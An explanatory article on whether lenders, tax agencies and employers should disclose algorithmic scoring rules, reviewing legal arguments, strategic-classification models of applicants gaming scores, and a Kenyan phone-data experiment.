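# Hiding a Model's Scores from the People Who Oversee It: Gaming Against Oversight in AI Decision Systems

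## What a decision score is, and why people disagree about showing it

A decision score is a number that a model computes about a person or a case before anyone decides what to do about it. Lenders estimate the probability that a borrower will default, tax authorities score returns to choose which ones to audit, and online platforms use scores to rank posts and sellers. Organisations often hide these scores from the people being scored, and sometimes from their own staff and outside inspectors. The usual reason is that people who know the score, or the formula behind it, will manipulate it. Critics reply that people cannot correct a score they cannot see. Both claims are about how people behave, so evidence can test them, and the answer may depend on whether the score is used for a loan or a search ranking, and on whether an applicant or an auditor sees it.

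### One loan application

In an invented example, a woman asks a lender for a small loan. The lender's model uses two facts about her, though a real one would use more. Her file at a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowing records from banks, shows one missed payment, and the email address she registered with does not contain her name. The model starts at −2.85 and adds 0.50 for the missed payment and 0.36 for the email address, which gives a sum *s* of −1.99. The standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), converts that sum into a probability of default of 0.12. The lender refuses everyone above 0.10, so it refuses her.

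In this example, 0.12 is the internal score and 0.10 is the cut-off. The inputs, weights and cut-off make up the scoring rule. The applicant is the scored person. The bank employee who enters her details, reads the result or signs the refusal is a frontline official. An override is that employee's departure from the score's recommendation, where this is permitted. An overseer is anyone responsible for checking the decisions: an official with power to override, an internal reviewer, an auditor, a regulator or a court.

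The weights are made up, but the inputs and the cut-off come from a real case. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018) studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped goods first and collected payment later. The shop screened out customers with a predicted default rate above 10 percent. It combined a credit-bureau score with traces that customers leave by using a website, such as the type of device, the time of day and the form of the email address. Customers with their own name in their email address were 30 percent less likely to default.

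Such scores are useful but often wrong. Given one customer who later paid and one who later defaulted, the bureau score alone ranks the two correctly 68.3 percent of the time. The website traces alone reach 69.6 percent and the combination 73.6 percent, so even the combination misranks about one pair in four. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter dating from 2007 in the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's credit-card manual for examiners, warns that scores at best approximate risk. The cut-off is a business choice that banks make according to how much risk they will accept. A lender willing to accept more risk might have set it at 0.15 with the same model and approved her.

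### What a lender can disclose, and to whom

The lender could give the applicant anything from a one-word decision to the program itself. Each additional detail makes the decision easier to check, and most also make it easier to get around.

| Item | In the loan example | What a checker gains | What a manipulator gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refused | Grounds to complain, little else | Little, unless someone collects many decisions |
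| Score | 0.12 | A number to compare with the rest of the file | Feedback on whether a change worked |
| Cut-off | 0.10 | How narrow the refusal was | How far the score has to move |
| Main reasons | Missed payment; email address | A chance to spot a false entry | The inputs worth changing |
| Weights | 0.50 and 0.36 | The means to recompute the score | The yield of each change |
| Code | The program that fetches and combines the inputs | Bugs and hidden substitutions | Little beyond the weights |

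Disclosing some facts about a model creates almost no risk of gaming. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) give two main examples, error rates and the share of good and bad decisions that each social group receives. An applicant who learns that the model wrongly refuses one good borrower in five cannot use that figure to alter her own file. Cofone and Strandburg would require anyone who uses a model for consequential decisions to disclose these statistics, and to give more detail where the statistics look bad.

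Who sees a piece of information matters as much as which piece is shown. A lender could tell the applicant her main reasons, show the branch employee the score, give the weights to an auditor and publish only the error rates. A court can see the code under a protective order, which limits who may read it. These audiences are not fully separate, since a member of the public may later become an applicant. Intermediaries also have their own interests, and Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to who funds an auditor's work. Lenders also keep their rules from competitors as trade secrets, a reason for secrecy unrelated to manipulation by applicants.

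### Gaming and improvement

A lender can't observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, so the model relies on proxies, which are measurable inputs that stand in for repayment. Gaming means changing the inputs to get a better decision without changing what the score is meant to measure. Improvement means changing what the score is meant to measure. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) illustrates the difference with a health score based on food purchases and a fitness tracker. Starting to exercise and eat well raises the score and makes a person healthier, while buying carrots without eating them and strapping the tracker to a dog raises the score without improving the person's health.

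The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, a maxim from financial policy that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which gave the mathematical study of this problem its name, uses the example of a school that admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. That number correlates with success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who hear of the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

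The two kinds of conduct can be harder to tell apart than in the examples of the dog and the attic. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when home buyers take out credit cards and pay them off to build a record, because doing so does not make them more responsible debtors. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) discuss a would-be borrower who pays her debts on time because she has learned that lenders look at this, and they call it a lesson in good financial behaviour. The conduct is nearly the same, and the disagreement is about its effect. A lender could settle it by tracking whether people who took up the habit for the sake of the score default less often than similar people who did not.

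### The case for hiding

The argument for secrecy needs four premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. People who learn the scoring rule can change the inputs.
2. The change breaks the link between input and outcome. An email address with a name in it no longer goes with repayment once every applicant has registered one.
3. Secrecy stops people from learning the rule.
4. The loss from gaming is greater than what checking would have gained.

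This argument fits tax auditing well, because taxpayers report much of the information that is scored, and some have a strong motive to misreport it. The US Internal Revenue Service scores returns to decide which to audit, and it keeps both the formula and each taxpayer's own score secret. Cofone and Strandburg report that judges have accepted the agency's reasoning that a taxpayer who knew her score could work to lower it and so avoid an audit.

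The third premise is weaker than it looks. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a rule can leak, and that outsiders can often learn it from the decisions alone. The loan applicant can apply twice, with two email addresses, and compare the answers. Secrecy makes the rule harder to learn but not impossible, and harder for some people than for others. Gaming takes information, time and money, so Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to be better at it in general, though people with more time or more at stake sometimes do better. A hidden rule may therefore stop casual gamers but not those who can pay for advice.

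People who cite the threat of gaming rarely compare the losses from disclosure with the gains. Cofone and Strandburg found people citing this threat to argue for secrecy about police surveillance, insurance pricing and credit scores, mostly without estimating those losses or gains. Designers can also defend against gaming without secrecy by adding inputs, changing the model often, introducing some randomness or preferring inputs that people cannot easily alter.

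Another reason for withholding a score applies only to officials. If they see the score before forming their own judgement, their judgement may shift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. This reason would hold even if nobody gamed the system.

### The case for showing

The opposing argument also has four premises, although the last can stand without the other three.

1. Scores contain errors.
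2. Some of these errors can come to light only if someone sees the score.
3. Overseers who see the score do find the errors and correct them.
4. Secrecy also protects decision-makers from scrutiny.

Nobody seriously disputes the first. The FDIC manual describes an easily missed error that arose when some banks did not report their customers' credit limits to the bureaus. A scoring model might then use a customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit. If a customer has a limit of 5,000 dollars, once owed 1,000 and now owes 900, she is using 18 percent of her credit, but the model computes 90 percent and lowers her score because her bank did not report the limit.

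That case also shows that the second premise needs qualifying. A branch employee who saw only the low score could not tell that a substitution had produced it. Someone also has to see the inputs or the reasons, and sometimes that is the person being scored. If the missed payment in the loan example belongs to another customer with a similar name, the correct sum is −2.49, the correct probability is about 0.08, and the lender should have approved the applicant. She would recognise the mistake at once, while an auditor with the full code might never notice it.

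The premise about overseers matters most and is the least certain. An official who sees a score can correct it if it is mistaken, but can also override a sound score and make the decision worse. The FDIC tells its examiners to expect banks to review how their overrides perform, a sensible precaution if overrides can't be assumed to help.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that decision-makers will tend to overstate the danger of gaming, deliberately or not, because disclosure exposes them to lawsuits, embarrassment and the expense of a better model, while most of the benefits go to other people. Gaming produces approvals that should have been refusals, so a lender that already tolerates many such approvals deserves suspicion when it gives gaming as its reason for secrecy. But a self-interested lender may still have a rule that would stop working if applicants could game it, so the argument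 cannot show that the danger is unreal in a given case.

### When gaming is possible

In 2019, Cofone and Strandburg proposed testing for that by checking how closely the proxy tracks the ideal criterion, how easily the scored person can change the proxy, and whether changing it leads to wrong decisions. Disclosure creates a serious danger only if the proxy tracks the criterion loosely, changing it is feasible and worth the effort, and doing so doesn't make the person more deserving of a good decision.

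The email address easily meets the first two conditions. It is only loosely connected with repayment, since people who use their own names are perhaps more careful, but using the name does not make them careful. Changing the address is free and takes minutes. The change removes the 0.36, which lowers the sum to −2.35 and the probability to about 0.09. The lender then approves an applicant who is no more likely to repay than before. Berg and colleagues note that some of the shop's other inputs would be harder to fake because they require an expensive phone or a change in shopping habits.

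It is harder to say whether the approval is a wrong decision. Of 100 applicants whom the model correctly scores at 0.12, 88 would repay and 12 would not. For the 88, the trick reverses a refusal they did not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg call this error correction and do not count it as gaming. For the other 12, it is gaming. But if the lender chose a cutoff of 0.10 because it loses money on riskier groups, it still loses money on the 100 applicants as a whole.

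The missed payment is more closely connected with repayment, and the applicant cannot rewrite a record that a bureau holds. She can pay on time until the old entry counts for less, and by then she probably is a better risk. Telling her about this input encourages her to pay on time or to have a false entry corrected, and it invites very little gaming.

So a lender could disclose one input and hide the other. Cofone and Strandburg go further and suggest that listing all the inputs is usually safe if the weights stay secret, because a person who does not know how the inputs combine cannot tell what to change. This is persuasive for a model with hundreds of interacting inputs. It is less persuasive for the email address, because changing it is free and an applicant can easily guess which change would help without knowing that it is worth 0.36.

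In their later article, Cofone and Strandburg add the quality of the whole rule to the test. A very accurate rule is usually hard to game, and a very poor one already makes so many mistakes that gaming can hardly make it worse. The real conflict arises with rules in between, which seem to include a score that misorders one pair in four. For some of these rules, they accept that a secret, gameable proxy may be the best available. Where gaming is a real danger, they propose publishing what nobody can exploit and showing the rest to an oversight body.

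### Who changes the inputs and who checks the output

That remedy works only if the oversight body cannot change the inputs. An auditor who receives the weights and a sample of old files can recompute every score but cannot alter a pending application. The only gaming-related reason to keep the rule from her is the risk that she passes it on. The case for showing the rule to an applicant is mixed, because she can change her email address but is also the person most likely to know that the missed payment is not hers.

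Frontline officials are the hard case for the 2019 test, which covers gaming by the person being scored. The test treats falsified data as a minor threat because that person seldom records the data, but officials often do. In child welfare, Saxena and Guha, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, found that caseworkers and foster parents heavily manipulated the data behind an assessment of children's needs. An employee may be able to change in a few keystrokes an input that is hard for an applicant to alter, and may have a reason to do so, such as a sales target or sympathy for the applicant.

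Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the people who check the output can also change the inputs. If they can't, an organisation can show the score only to them, but otherwise showing them the score also gives them an opportunity to manipulate it. Suppose the lender's model also used the applicant's income, which staff type in at the branch. An employee who sees a score of 0.12 against a cut-off of 0.10 can phone the bureau about the missed payment, or can raise the income figure until the score falls to 0.099.

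## Mathematical models of hiding and revealing a scoring rule

Applicants can game a lender's scoring rule, for example by changing their email address. To judge whether this is a problem, the lender needs to compare how many wrong decisions it makes when applicants know the rule with how many it makes when they don't. Over the past decade, computer scientists and economists have built models that calculate both numbers. In some, the lender gains by publishing the rule, even though every applicant games it as far as she can. In others, it gains by hiding the rule or revealing part of it. The results usually differ because the models make different assumptions about what applicants know or how much money or effort a change takes.

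### The publish-then-respond game

Hardt and colleagues set out the basic model, strategic classification, as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and the people it scores move second.

1. The decision-maker studies past cases with known outcomes and publishes a rule.
2. Each person works out the cheapest change to her features that would get her approved. She makes the change if it costs less than approval is worth to her, and otherwise stays as she is.
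3. The decision-maker applies the published rule to the changed features. Its payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by what they were before they changed anything.

Let *h*(*x*) be the true class of a person with features *x*, *f* the published rule, and *c*(*x*, *y*) the cost of changing features from *x* to *y*. The person moves to the point Δ(*x*) that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). The decision-maker wants the rule *f* for which *f*(Δ(*x*)) equals *h*(*x*) as often as possible. Since it knows the cost function, it can work out how people would respond to each rule it might publish and pick one that already allows for their response, called a strategy-robust rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move before the followers choose theirs. Here the decision-maker commits to using the rule it published, since otherwise people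 would respond to whatever they expected it to do instead.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently find a rule very close to the best one when each state has its own cost to reach, as with the number of books in a house. For arbitrary costs, they proved that no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

### A cut-off on a scale from 0 to 100

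Suppose a lender's applicants are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified, meaning they would repay. Each applicant gains 1 unit of utility from approval and loses 0.1 for each point she moves up the scale, so she will move up at most 10 points. Moving up changes her measurement but not her chance of repaying.

If the lender publishes a cut-off of 50, everyone between 40 and 50 climbs to 50, and the lender wrongly approves 10 percent of all applicants. If it publishes a cut-off of 60, everyone between 50 and 60 climbs to 60, but the climb costs too much for anyone below 50. The lender then sorts everyone correctly, but a fifth of the qualified applicants bear an average cost of 0.5 for an approval they deserved anyway. Averaged over all qualified applicants, the cost is 0.1, which researchers call the social burden of the rule.

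The table adds cases in which applicants are mistaken about the cut-off or have no idea of it.

| True cut-off | What applicants believe | Wrong decisions, as a share of all applicants | Who pays to climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10% approved wrongly | Those from 40 to 50 |
| 60 | 60 | None | Those from 50 to 60 |
| 60 | 50 | 10% refused wrongly | Those from 40 to 50, in vain |
| 60 | 59 | 10% refused wrongly | Those from 49 to 59, in vain |
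| 60 | 61 | 1% refused wrongly | Those from 51 to 61 |
| 50 | Nothing, so nobody moves | None | Nobody |

The lender makes no mistakes with a hidden cut-off of 50, provided that nobody finds it out. Unqualified applicants scoring between 40 and 50 who learn the cut-off can raise their scores and be approved. If one in ten of them learns it, the lender wrongly approves 1 percent of all applicants, and this error rises to 10 percent if they all do. With a published cut-off of 60, the lender makes no mistakes. A lender that counts only mistakes therefore gains nothing from secrecy in this example, and does worse if the cut-off leaks. Complete secrecy does, however, spare qualified applicants from having to raise their scores to reach 60.

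Partial knowledge of the cut-off does the most damage when the lender has set it at 60 because it expects applicants to raise their scores. Applicants at 55 who believe the cut-off is 50 see no need to do so, and the lender refuses them. Underestimating the cut-off by a single point can be just as bad. Applicants who think it is 59 raise their scores to exactly 59, because nobody does more than she thinks she needs to, and the lender refuses them all. Overestimating by a point does much less harm, since only applicants who start between 50 and 51 give up.

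### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines a general measure of this kind of loss, called the price of opacity. It is a rule's error when people respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error when they know the rule. In the example where the cut-off is 60 but applicants think it is 50 or 59, the error is 10 percent when they guess and zero when they know, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points. When the price of opacity is positive, the decision-maker would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

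Hiding the cut-off can also reduce the lender's errors. Suppose the cut-off is 50 but applicants think it is 45. Those between 35 and 45 raise their scores to 45, those between 45 and 50 stay where they are, and both groups fail, so the lender makes no mistakes. If it published the cut-off, it would misjudge 10 percent of applicants.

To find out when the price must be positive, Ghalme and colleagues look at everyone whose decision depends on whether she knows the rule or merely guesses at it. They call this group the enlargement set. They prove that the rule approves every member of the set if it is public and refuses every member if it is hidden. Refusing the qualified members is a mistake and refusing the unqualified ones corrects a mistake, so the price equals the share of applicants who are qualified members minus the share who are unqualified members. The published rule gets every unqualified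 member wrong, so their share cannot exceed its error rate. It follows that the price is positive whenever

P(*E*) > 2 · err(*f*\*, *f*\*) + 2ε₁,

where P(*E*) is the share of applicants in the enlargement set, err(*f*\*, *f*\*) is the error of the best possible published rule, and ε₁ is the additional error of the rule that the decision-maker actually found. In the example with a true cut-off of 60 and a believed one of 50, the set contains the applicants between 50 and 60. It makes up 10 percent of the population, the published rule makes no errors, and the condition holds. Where the condition fails, the price may still be positive.

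Guessing the rule well does not remove the problem, because people who respond to a rule cluster just at the threshold they think it sets, so even a small error affects many of them. Ghalme and colleagues simulated applicants with normally distributed scores, each of whom learned the rule from a sample of earlier decisions. The guesses were almost perfect with samples of about 30 decisions, but the price of opacity still levelled off at roughly 30 percentage points by about 100.

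They then studied 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending platform, using six features that a borrower could change, such as the amount requested and the share of available card credit in use. A strategy-robust rule did about as well with fully informed applicants as an ordinary rule did with applicants who changed nothing. When each simulated applicant had to infer the rule from a few earlier decisions, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points. It was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than any borrower could collect from friends. With small samples, secrecy led the rule to reject roughly half of the qualified applicants.

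Prosper's data also record who is connected to whom, so Ghalme and colleagues could model applicants as learning from Prosper's decisions on their contacts' loan applications. One user would have been approved on her true features, but the platform had turned down all but one of her contacts. In the model, she therefore misjudged the rule, altered her application and was refused. Such cases suggest that secrecy harms poorly connected people more. But the researchers calculated the changes to applications rather than observing them, and they counted people as qualified if Prosper had given them a good risk score, whether or not they repaid. The experiment measures how much harm wrong guesses would do if borrowers guessed and changed their applications in this way.

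The comparison's design also favours publication, because it takes a rule built for informed applicants and then hides it. In the worked example the hidden cut-off is 60, but a lender that intended to keep its rule secret, and expected nobody to respond to it, would have chosen 50. Ghalme and colleagues address this by also studying a decision-maker that knows exactly how people's guesses depend on its rule, and they prove that it can learn a nearly optimal rule even while hiding it. The price of opacity therefore matters mainly for firms that adopt a strategy-robust rule and then keep it secret as an extra precaution, because they no longer know what their applicants are responding to.

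### When publishing changes what applicants work on

All the changes considered so far are gaming. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies an employer that uses a causal feature, such as education, which makes people better at the job, and a correlational feature, such as wearing glasses, which is only associated with talent. Education is easier for talented applicants to get. Anyone can wear glasses with very little effort, but applicants don't know that the employer considers glasses unless it publishes its rule.

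Publishing the rule makes glasses useless as a signal, since every applicant then wears them. Opponents of disclosure predict this, but the employer can still come out ahead. In an invented example, half the applicants are talented, and 80 percent of the talented wear glasses, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The job is worth 1 to an applicant, and a degree costs a talented applicant 0.5 and anyone else 1.2. While the rule is secret, a talented applicant already has an 80 percent chance of the job. A degree could raise that by at most 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to her, so she does not study. The employer hires the applicants with glasses and misjudges one applicant in five.

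Once the employer publishes its scoring rule, a talented applicant without a degree looks like everyone else. If the average applicant is not worth the wage, the employer hires nobody without a degree. A talented applicant then gains 0.5 by getting one, while an untalented applicant would lose by doing the same. The employer therefore hires only the talented, and its accuracy rises from 80 to 100 percent even though it has lost a useful predictor. Both groups of applicants are worse off. The expected payoff for the talented falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after the cost of the degree, and the payoff for the untalented falls from 0.2 to 0.

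Wang and colleagues find this opposition of interests in most, but not all, cases where the employer prefers to publish. If education costs the two groups nearly the same, both may study and get hired. The employer then cannot tell them apart, but it gains if education raises output enough, and the applicants may gain too. They also find, counterintuitively, that an employer can have more reason to publish when the correlational feature predicts well, because a strong predictor lets talented people rely on it and neglect the feature that would make them more productive.

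Wang and colleagues chose to look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's conduct is the best reply to the other's, to rule out the possibility that publishing helps the employer only by letting it commit to a rule first. The result depends on education being easier for talented applicants to obtain. It also assumes that outsiders cannot guess the correlational feature. If applicants can guess it, the employer has already lost it as a predictor and gives up less by publishing.

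### Applicants who know only the old rules

Most lenders revise their rules, and applicants often know how a rule used to work better than how it works now. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who arrive one at a time while the decision-maker updates its rule after mistakes. If the current rule is hidden, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules. The most recent past rule has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, applicants in effect remember only the last rule. When γ is 0.9, the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so applicants in effect remember about ten rounds.

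That sum, (1 − γ)⁻¹, is the factor by which hiding can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes. Suppose qualified loan applicants can add either a guarantor or a savings account to their files, but not both. The lender has long approved files with a guarantor, but learns that it should look for a savings account instead and changes its rule without telling applicants. They keep bringing guarantors until the new rule outweighs the old one in their memory. After *n* rounds the new rule has a weight of 1 − γⁿ, which passes one half after 7 rounds if γ is 0.9 and after 69 rounds if γ is 0.99. In each of those rounds the lender refuses a qualified applicant, even though its new rule is right. If the lender had announced the change, applicants would have switched at once.

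Hiding the rule can also keep the lender from learning applicants' true features. When people know the rule, anyone who cannot pass has no reason to change her file, so a refused applicant's file shows her true features. Someone who misjudges a hidden rule may change her file and still fail, and the lender cannot tell what her original features were. Shao and colleagues express this loss as a factor *k*ᵢₙ, the largest number of true profiles that people can disguise as the same profile.

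Earlier research showed that a decision-maker who publishes the rule can limit mistakes to a multiple of *k*ₒᵤₜ · *d*, where *k*ₒᵤₜ is the largest number of profiles any one person can adopt and *d* measures the complexity of the rules under consideration. When the rule is hidden, the best general bound on mistakes that Shao and colleagues found is larger by a factor of about (1 − γ)⁻¹ · *k*ᵢₙ. They prove that each of these two factors is unavoidable in some situations, but not that both can be unavoidable at once.

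These bounds are for the worst case, in which an adversary picks the order of applicants and the decision-maker uses no randomness. An ordinary lender whose applicants remember ten rounds will not necessarily make ten times as many mistakes. The conclusion also depends on the model's assumption that applicants know every past rule exactly, as they might where universities publish last year's admission scores. Secrecy then only delays their knowledge of a rule. The results have little bearing on a credit bureau that has never published any of its formulas.

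### Rules that include a lottery

A decision-maker can publish its rule and still leave people uncertain by deciding some cases at random. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) credits Braverman and Garg with showing that the most accurate rule may need such randomness. In the worked example, suppose the lender announces a chance of approval that rises steadily from zero at a score of 45 to certainty at 55. Each extra point then adds 0.1 to an applicant's chance and costs her 0.1, so nobody gains by raising their score. The lender misjudges 2.5 percent of applicants, all with scores between 45 and 55, compared with 10 percent under a published cut-off of 50. A published cut-off of 60 is even more accurate, but it makes qualified applicants pay to raise their scores. Podimata adds that random decisions may be legally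 problematic, and an applicant refused with a score of 54 would have reason to complain.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, asked whether a lender that picks its scoring rule at random should do so before or after the applicant alters her file. As in the work of Shao and colleagues, applicants arrive one by one in an order that an adversary chooses. The lender assigns probabilities to several rules and draws one of them. If it draws before she alters her file, it shows her the chosen rule.

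Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the lender is better protected if it draws its rule first and shows it to applicants, even though a later draw would give them less to go on. If the lender draws its rule after applicants respond, an adversary can force it to make many times the mistakes of the best single rule, and the multiple grows with the number of changes open to an applicant. If it draws first and shows the result, the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best single rule grows more slowly than the number of applicants, so the excess per applicant shrinks towards zero. They explain that the lender needs randomness against the adversary who chooses the applicants, while openness towards the applicants helps both sides.

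In one of their methods, the lender approves every applicant at randomly chosen times. This removes any reason to change a file, so the lender sees applicants as they are. A real lender would lose money on the bad loans.

### Telling applicants part of the rule

Lenders usually have options between publishing all of a scoring rule and publishing none of it. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) let the decision-maker announce a set of possible rules that must include the true one. Applicants start with shared beliefs about the rule, discard any rules the announcement excludes, and choose the change with the best expected result.

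In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 2, people at 1.9 or above are qualified, approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 1. The highest cut-off available is 2. If the lender publishes that cut-off, everyone above 1 can reach it for less than approval is worth, and the lender gets only 55 percent of decisions right. Suppose instead that the lender keeps the cut-off at 2 but says only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and that applicants think 1.8 has a probability of 90 percent. Going from 1.8 to 2 costs 0.2 but adds only 0.1 to the chance of approval they expect, so an applicant at 1.8 has no reason to do it. For applicants who start above 1.9, reaching 2 costs less than 0.1, so they do it, and the lender approves all the qualified applicants and no one else.

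This perfect result depends on applicants putting most of their confidence in the wrong cut-off, even though the announcement is truthful. The 45 percent of applicants who start between 0.9 and 1.8 all work to reach 1.8 and are then refused. In this example the lender could also have said nothing, because applicants already considered only these two cut-offs possible.

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem that provides a better case for partial release when applicants consider every cut-off in some range equally likely. On the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose the lender's cut-off is fixed at 55.

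- If it publishes 55, those between 45 and 50 climb and pass, and 5 percent of decisions are wrong.
- If it says nothing and applicants think the cut-off could be anywhere from 40 to 70, an extra point adds less to their chances than it costs. Nobody moves, and the lender wrongly refuses those between 50 and 55, again 5 percent.
- If it says that the cut-off lies between 52 and 60, the range is narrow enough to make climbing to 60 worthwhile for everyone above 50 and for nobody below. The lender makes no mistakes.

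The vague announcement has the same effect as publishing a cut-off of 60, and it makes even applicants at 57 spend effort raising their scores unnecessarily. It is useful mainly to a decision-maker that cannot change the actual cut-off.

Cohen and colleagues also consider wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately. For a given cut-off at or above the qualified level, full publication leads to no more wrongful refusals than any other announcement, whatever applicants believed beforehand. This is because someone who would not make the effort to reach a cut-off she knew for certain will not make the effort to reach one she only suspects. But saying nothing never leads to more wrongful approvals than full publication. A benefits agency that worries most about turning away eligible people therefore has more reason to publish than a lender that worries most about bad loans.

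*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) adds a regulator that limits how vague the announcement may be. The decision-maker chooses the rule and the announcement together. Applicants are cautious and make a change only if it would get them approved under every rule listed in the announcement. For example, an employer might say that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, and candidates who are strong in only one may find that preparing for both takes too much effort.

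An employer who hides only the cut-off achieves little. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that a vague cut-off has the same effect as a clear one when changes are harder to make, so it can discourage gaming but cannot raise the highest achievable accuracy. Vagueness about the weights can raise that maximum. On artificial data they constructed to show the effect, a rule trained for full publication got 88.4 percent of decisions right. Announcing two candidate rules raised this to 94.5 percent, and announcing three raised it to 99.2 percent.

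Vagueness helped only up to a point. On survey data about employment in Alabama, with simulated responses, accuracy rose as the regulator allowed wider ranges for the weights and then levelled off, because the trained rule stopped using the extra room. In another simulation, the social burden first fell and then rose as the list of possible rules grew. Hikri and Rosenfeld also tested a rule trained for full openness whose weights they blurred afterwards. Its accuracy soon dropped to 50 percent, the level of chance on data with equal numbers of each class. Ghalme and colleagues had already found, in a different model, that adding secrecy to a rule designed for openness does harm.

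These results depend heavily on how people deal with uncertainty. Suppose the true cut-off is 60 and the lender announces a range from 50 to 60. Applicants who consider each value equally likely gain nothing by raising their scores, so they don't, and the lender wrongly refuses 10 percent. Cautious applicants, of the kind Hikri and Rosenfeld describe, raise their scores to 60 if they can, and the lender makes no mistakes. Podimata notes that no model of partial information has become standard, and a lender can't tell from the mathematics which kind of applicant it has.

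### Unknown costs and missing overseers

A published strategy-robust rule works only as well as the lender's estimate of what it costs applicants to raise their scores. If a point costs 0.05 instead of 0.1, applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points, and a published cut-off of 60 lets in everyone from 40 upwards. If a point costs 0.2, they will raise them by only up to 5 points, and the same cut-off shuts out the qualified applicants between 50 and 55. Podimata reports a proof by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld that training on a single assumed cost gives no useful general guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose training against the worst case in a range of costs.

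Hardt and colleagues' method may work under looser conditions than the proof assumes. They tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using costs that roughly reflected what a spammer loses by removing, for example, a link. Their rule beat a standard one even when those costs were quite inaccurate and there was only a little gaming. However, the spammers' responses were simulated, and a strategy-robust rule was not tried on people who could really respond until a later field test in Kenya.

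The assumption that applicants respond rationally is just as strong. Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to find an applicant's best move can grow exponentially with the number of rules she considers possible, so real applicants are unlikely to find it. Podimata describes work by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which standard methods proved brittle once people departed from the exact best response, and work by Ebrahimi and colleagues in which people who misjudge a feature's importance overshoot or undershoot the cut-off. Applicants can still make such errors when the rule is published if they misread it.

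The largest omission in these models is the other half of the dispute, which is whether disclosure and review catch mistakes. All of them assume that a person's file is accurate until she changes it herself and that nobody reviews decisions, so disclosure can affect accuracy only by changing how applicants behave, not by exposing errors. Suppose that 4 percent of the lender's applicants are qualified people whose files contain someone else's missed payments, which put them far below any cut-off. Every rule in the table refuses them. If half of them would spot the error and get it corrected after seeing their scores and the reasons for them, disclosure would prevent wrong decisions in 2 percent of cases. With a cut-off of 60, nothing offsets this gain. With a cut-off of 50, it does not make up for the 10 percent who climb above it. None of the models includes an estimate of how many errors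 people find, or of how often an official's override makes a decision worse.

These models would be even harder to apply to officials who can alter the inputs. Raising the cut-off works only if changing the inputs is hard enough to keep unqualified applicants from reaching it. An employee who types in an applicant's income can change it with almost no effort, so any applicant could reach any cut-off.

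## Experiments that told people how they are scored

The mathematical models assume that applicants who know a scoring rule will change their inputs whenever doing so benefits them on balance. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment in Nairobi, which ended in January 2020, that tested this assumption. In the experiment, 1,557 Kenyans installed an app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them according to what a model inferred about them. The researchers showed some participants the model's formula and kept it from others.

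The app imitated digital credit, in which lenders grant small loans by phone based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they rewarded participants whom the model classed as, for example, high earners. Making a few extra calls in a week doesn't raise a person's income, so any change made for the reward was gaming.

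### How easily people could fake each behaviour

To build a strategy-robust rule, the researchers first measured how hard each behaviour is to fake. In some weeks they paid participants a flat sum and recorded their ordinary phone use. In others they picked one behaviour at random and paid only for that, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few participants instead lost money for each call or text. Comparing the two kinds of week showed how far people would change a behaviour for a given reward.

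Björkegren and colleagues summarise the response in a formula:

x* = x + C⁻¹β

Here *x* is a person's usual weekly behaviour, β is the payment for one more unit of each behaviour, *C* holds the costs of changing those behaviours, and *x*\* is the person's behaviour once she knows the rule. The standard rule for detecting high earners added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. The estimated cost of changing calls was 0.48, so the formula predicts 0.625/0.48, or about 1.3, extra calls a week. The same rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The cost for texts was only 0.035, so the formula predicts about 11 fewer texts a week.

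The formula assumes that doubling a change quadruples its cost, which makes the response proportional to the reward. The data roughly fit this, although people reacted less to deductions than to payments. Dividing one cent by the estimated cost gives the change that each cent of reward would produce.

| Behaviour | Predicted weekly change per cent of reward |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
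| Outgoing calls | 2.1 |
| Incoming calls | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text the participant | 0.2 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | Practically none |

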